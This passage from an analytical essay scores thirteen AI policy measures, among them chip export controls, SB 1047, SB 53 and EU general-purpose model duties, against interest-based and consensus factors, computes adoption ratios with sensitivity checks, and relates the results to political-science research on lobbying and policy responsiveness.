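The interest-based account predicts that Congress will adopt the register first. The ideas-based account predicts a better chance for the safe harbor than its security fit and industry acceptance would suggest. If Congress adopted the safe harbor first, over the developers' objections, that would be evidence that agreement among rival camps had an effect. A single case could still be a coincidence, particularly if a scandal over a silenced researcher came just before the vote.

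## Scoring the measures against each factor

Comparing thirteen measures can show which factors usually accompany adoption, whereas a single case can be a coincidence. The list has to include failed measures, because a factor shared by every adopted measure explains little if the failed ones had it too.

Each score is based on positions and estimates from before the decision. A measure gets a Yes for security fit if the government already had both a relevant security goal and the power to act on it. It gets a Yes for industry acceptance if most companies with a known position supported or tolerated it, and for low cost if no group faced a large burden. The test for consensus is looser than its definition. A measure gets a Yes if a joint text or a majority of surveyed experts backed its main elements, even though the surveys didn't record which camp each expert belonged to. A question mark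 means that a reasonable person could score the cell the other way.

| Measure | Security fit | Companies accepted | Low cost | Consensus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early chip controls (2022–23)** | Yes | No? | No? | No | Binding; survives, with exceptions |
| **Diffusion Rule** | Yes? | No | No | No | Binding; reversed |
| **Testing agreements** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Voluntary |
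| **June 2026 review order** | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Voluntary |
| **Order on Anthropic's models** | No? | No | No | No | Binding; reversed |
| **SB 53** | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Binding; survives |
| **EU duties on general-purpose models** | No | No | No? | Yes? | Binding; survives |
| **Local data-center limits** | No | No | No? | No | Binding; too new to judge |
| **SB 1047** | No | No | No | Yes? | Vetoed |
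| **Licensing** | No | No? | No | No | Not adopted |
| **Compute caps** | No | No | No | No | Not adopted |
| **Mandatory pre-release testing (US)** | No | No? | No | Yes? | Not adopted |
| **Moratorium on state laws** | No | Yes | No? | No | Not adopted |

The chip controls get a No for industry acceptance because Nvidia's calm statements about the early controls came after the rules were out, while Jensen Huang warned of enormous damage before the second round. Developers were divided over licensing in 2023, and OpenAI later turned against it. The order on Anthropic's models gets a No for security fit because a forecaster in early June 2026 would have found the goal but probably not the power to pursue it. The moratorium would have cost companies nothing, but it would have burdened the states.

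### The ratios

We compare the factors by dividing each one's frequency among adopted measures by its frequency among measures that weren't adopted. Suppose a factor appeared in 7 of 8 adopted measures and 2 of 7 rejected ones. The frequencies would be 0.875 and 0.286, and the ratio about 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the factor was equally common in both groups and didn't help predict adoption.

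In the real table, governments adopted eight measures and did not adopt five. Two of the factors never appear among the five that were not adopted, so calculating their ratios would mean dividing by zero. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total. For security fit, this gives shares of 4.5/9 = 0.50 among the adopted measures and 0.5/6 = 0.083 among the others, a ratio of 6.0.

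| Factor | Adopted, of 8 | Not adopted, of 5 | Plain ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security fit** | 4 | 0 | None | 6.0 |
| **Low cost** | 3 | 0 | None | 4.7 |
| **Companies accepted** | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| **Consensus** | 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

The interest-based account predicts this order, with consensus last. But the numbers are small. If we assigned four Yes labels at random among the thirteen measures, the chance that all four would fall on the eight adopted ones is 8/13 × 7/12 × 6/11 × 5/10, or about 10 percent. For the three labels under low cost, the chance is about 20 percent, so luck could easily have produced either result.

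### Changing the disputed scores

The next table repeats the calculation with different answers in the disputed cells. All the ratios are adjusted ones.

| Change | Security fit | Companies accepted | Low cost | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| **Order on Anthropic fits security** | 7.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| **Diffusion Rule doesn't fit security** | 4.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
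| **A security goal is enough, without a power** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| **Companies accepted the early chip controls** | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| **Companies accepted licensing and mandatory testing** | 6.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| **Companies opposed the June order and SB 53** | 6.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| **Chip controls, EU duties and data-center limits were cheap** | 6.0 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| **The moratorium was cheap** | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
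| **SB 1047 lacked consensus** | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| **Diffusion Rule counts as not adopted** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| **Voluntary measures left out** | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Security fit and low cost usually rank highest, though their order sometimes changes. The order of industry acceptance and agreement among rival camps can also change, and the ratio for acceptance can fall below 1. Much of the apparent success of acceptance as a predictor comes from the two voluntary measures, which companies could decline.

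The scores change most when the definition of security fit changes. Licensing and mandatory testing also served security goals, and so did the moratorium if American leadership in AI counts as one. If a security goal is enough to qualify, security fit appears in five of the eight adopted measures and three of the five failures, which is almost the same rate. A security goal alone therefore doesn't predict adoption here, and all of the factor's predictive value comes from also requiring an existing power.

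That power may reflect a simpler factor, which is whether the executive could act alone. The US executive branch could carry out five of the measures without a vote, and it went ahead with all of them: the early chip controls, the Diffusion Rule, the testing agreements, the June order and the order on Anthropic's models. Seven others needed a legislature to pass them, and only two became law. Whether the executive could act alone has an adjusted ratio of 7.3, higher than any of the four factors in the original table. That ratio is probably somewhat inflated, because an agency can drop an idea without anyone hearing about it, while a failed bill leaves a public record.

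Consensus is the hardest factor to score fairly. If it requires both camps to have backed a measure by name beforehand, mandatory testing comes closest, because the joint text of November 2025 endorsed outside evaluations, though by independent auditors and not a government board. Almost no measure in the table meets that definition, so the low ratio for consensus is weak evidence about whether it predicts adoption. An intermediate definition counts expert surveys but excludes every form of government testing, and also SB 1047, because the surveys didn't ask about its liability and shutdown clauses. Consensus then appears in two adopted measures and no failed ones, for a ratio of 3.3, which would rank it above acceptance but below cost and security fit.

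### Necessary or sufficient?

None of the four factors is necessary for adoption, because governments adopted at least one measure that lacked each factor. SB 53 had no security fit, the Diffusion Rule had neither industry acceptance nor low cost, and the early chip controls had no agreement among rival camps.

A factor is sufficient if governments adopt every measure that has it. In the table, security fit and low cost both pass this test, since governments adopted all four measures with security fit and all three with low cost. Industry acceptance fails because the moratorium had it and was not adopted. Agreement among rival camps fails because SB 1047 and mandatory testing had it and were not adopted. Outside the table, security fit also fails, because it would have predicted more additions to the Commerce Department's export blacklist after October 2025. Low cost might fail too in a longer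 list, because many low-cost proposals attract no interest.

The order on Anthropic's models, the EU duties and the data-center limits were all adopted, though they have none of the three factors in the interest-based account. A defender of that account can make the order fit by accepting the Commerce Department's claim of legal power, and the data-center limits fit by counting residents' utility bills as a cost of doing nothing, but the EU duties are harder to reconcile with it.

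Consensus looks better as a predictor of survival. Two of the three surviving binding measures, SB 53 and the EU duties, had consensus, while the two that the government reversed, the Diffusion Rule and the order on Anthropic's models, did not. However, SB 53 and the EU duties are laws, and the reversed measures were agency actions, which officials can cancel much more easily. SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year.

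### The discriminating cases

Turning each account into a forecasting rule shows where they disagree. A simple rule for the interest-based account predicts adoption if a measure has security fit, or if companies accept it and it costs little. This rule gets 10 of the 13 outcomes right. A rule that predicts adoption whenever there is consensus gets 7 right, fewer than the 8 from predicting adoption every time. The comparison favors the interest-based rule because it uses more factors and its author could have adjusted it after seeing the outcomes.

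The two rules disagree about five measures.

| Measure | Interest-based rule | Consensus rule | Outcome | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early chip controls** | Adopt | Reject | Adopted | Interests |
| **Diffusion Rule** | Adopt | Reject | Adopted, then reversed | Interests, weakly |
| **SB 1047** | Reject | Adopt | Vetoed | Interests |
| **Mandatory pre-release testing** | Reject | Adopt | Not adopted so far | Interests, for now |
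| **EU duties** | Reject | Adopt | Adopted | Ideas |

The score of four to one overstates the case against the ideas-based account. That account is compatible with governments acting when camps disagree, so the two export rules count only against using consensus as a forecasting tool. Mandatory testing is unsettled because Congress could still pass it in 2027. The remaining two cases, SB 1047 and the EU duties, support opposite conclusions.

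SB 1047 is the stronger of the two cases because it can be compared closely with SB 53. The two bills had much the same expert support and differed mainly in cost and in how hard companies fought them. The comparison is imperfect because Newsom's expert group published its report between his decisions on the two bills.

The EU duties come close to refuting the strong interest-based account, but it is unclear whether they cost developers a lot. Even if they did, the order of events doesn't show that expert agreement influenced the European Parliament, which may have had its own reasons.

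### Linked cases and overlapping factors

The thirteen measures are not independent tests. The Diffusion Rule extended the earlier chip controls, the June order built on the testing agreements, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 with the veto of SB 1047 in mind. The last row among the adopted measures also combines 41 local votes. If each vote had its own row, 40 successes and one failure would replace a single success, and the plain ratio for acceptance would drop from 1.9 to about 0.4.

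Acceptance and low cost have the same score in twelve of the thirteen rows and differ only on the moratorium. This table therefore can't show whether governments adopted SB 53 and the testing agreements because they cost little or because companies accepted them. A regression wouldn't help, since it needs more cases where one factor changes and the other doesn't.

The table covers only well-known measures and omits hundreds of obscure AI bills that died in committee. Three of the five failures never received a final vote, so "not adopted" covers both a governor's refusal and a lack of attention. Anyone who scores the measures now also knows how they turned out. The table would be more trustworthy if two people who didn't know the outcomes scored the original documents separately.

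### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided the problem of famous cases by sampling organizations from federal lobbying reports, with the most active more likely to be selected. They asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last issue he or she had worked on, which produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

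Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Most changes were large. After four years, policy had changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13. Governments adopted 62 percent of the measures in the AI table, but policy changed on only 41 percent of these issues, so the AI table probably contains too many successes.

Money was a weak predictor of which side won. Depending on how Baumgartner and colleagues measured resources, the better-equipped side got what it wanted on 45 to 56 percent of issues, which is close to chance. One reason is that wealthy groups often faced other wealthy groups. Large imbalances were rare, and they helped defenders of existing policy more than challengers. Challengers succeeded on 5 of the 12 issues where they had far more resources, while defenders kept policy unchanged on 6 of the 7 issues where they had far more.

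The position of the president's administration mattered much more. In the model for groups defending existing policy, they had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change and a 29 percent chance if it was. This fits the AI record. Trump's opposition, which none of the three factors captures, helps explain why federal bills stalled.

The study also bears somewhat on consensus, because unusual alliances were common. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who normally fought each other over prices, together won more public money for AIDS drugs. Phone companies recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organizations to help abolish a tax on phone service, but the effort failed. Business groups beat labor unions on 9 of 11 issues, but won only 9 of 16 against coalitions that included citizen groups. Broad coalitions seem to help, though allies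 who want the same tax cut are a different case from experts who disagree about a technology.

These results don't show that companies lack power. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so a company that likes current law can win by doing very little. In 2023, existing policy didn't require AI developers to get a license or run tests, and it didn't cap their compute. The advantage of the status quo could explain those three failures without any of the four factors.

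### Whose preferences count

A 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page comes closer to testing this dispute. They asked whether one group's wishes still predict policy after accounting for everyone else's. The strong interest-based account denies that consensus would still predict policy after that kind of adjustment. They used 1,779 survey questions about federal policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th income percentile, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups.

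Bashir (2015) reprints their main result. On their own, the preferences of average citizens strongly predicted policy, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included affluent citizens and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, while the coefficients for the two added groups were 0.76 and 0.56. This full model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, though many journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

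Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. Bashir simulated data with that overlap and gave average citizens a true effect of about 0.4, but the method still estimated their effect at essentially zero in more than 20 percent of trials. Gilens and Page replied that his simulated data didn't match theirs. If the overlap is a problem with 1,779 cases, thirteen cases are far too few to separate the effects. Bashir also found that at least nine questions about the North American trade agreement were counted as separate victories for the affluent. The 41 data-center votes could dominate the AI table in a similar way.

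*When do the Rich Win?*, another critique, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. Of the policy changes that only the affluent favored, 40 of 107 went ahead, compared with 20 of the 78 that only the middle favored. The affluent's success rate on these changes was about 1.5 times the middle's, a much smaller gap than the headlines implied.

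*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) argues that studying only disagreements can also mislead. A reader gives an example in the comments on Gelman's *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026). Suppose a government gives rich and poor equal weight. One proposal has the support of 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich, and another has the reverse. Both average 50 percent support, so they are equally likely to pass, and anyone who looks only at these two proposals will conclude that neither group matters.

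The same problem arises in AI policy when we rely on cases where interests and consensus conflict. These cases can suggest which factor prevails, but they can't show that the other has no effect. Its influence might appear mostly when the two align, as they did for the testing agreements and SB 53.

Gilens's *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* also distinguishes influencing a policy from merely getting the policy one wants. A Yes in the acceptance column shows only that companies could accept the result. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the findings on lobbying and on preferences can both be true, because the total resources on each side may cancel out while the positions of a few top groups still matter. For AI, this is a reason to record which companies objected and which policymakers would listen to them, as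 well as how much the industry spent.

### Scoring the text of a bill

Software could score far more than thirteen measures if it rated them on the right factors. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026) built a tool that rates AI policies on five subjects: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They interviewed 24 experts, chose 91 model policies, and divided the five subjects into 31 weighted topics, such as export controls and whistleblower protections.

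The tool splits a document into overlapping 200-word passages. A language model converts each passage and each topic's definition into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each topic, the tool keeps the score of the passage that matches best. Carvão and colleagues tried it on 883 American policy documents.

The scores measure how closely a text matches each of five subjects, not whether the text promotes, restricts or exempts what it mentions. A bill to abolish export controls could therefore score about as high as a bill to impose them. The scores also don't measure political feasibility, because none of the subjects covers company positions, compliance costs, votes or the president's views. The paper doesn't claim to judge whether a policy is effective or desirable.

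The tool's national security score can't stand in for security fit either. The 20 model policies that the team filed under safety and security averaged 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety and security. The averages were close mostly because both subjects include cybersecurity. More importantly, the score reflects what a bill discusses, and in the table of thirteen measures, a security goal without an existing power to act on it did not predict adoption. To forecast adoption, researchers would need to combine the tool's scores with records of which proposals became law, what each company said beforehand, and whether an agency could already act without a new statute.
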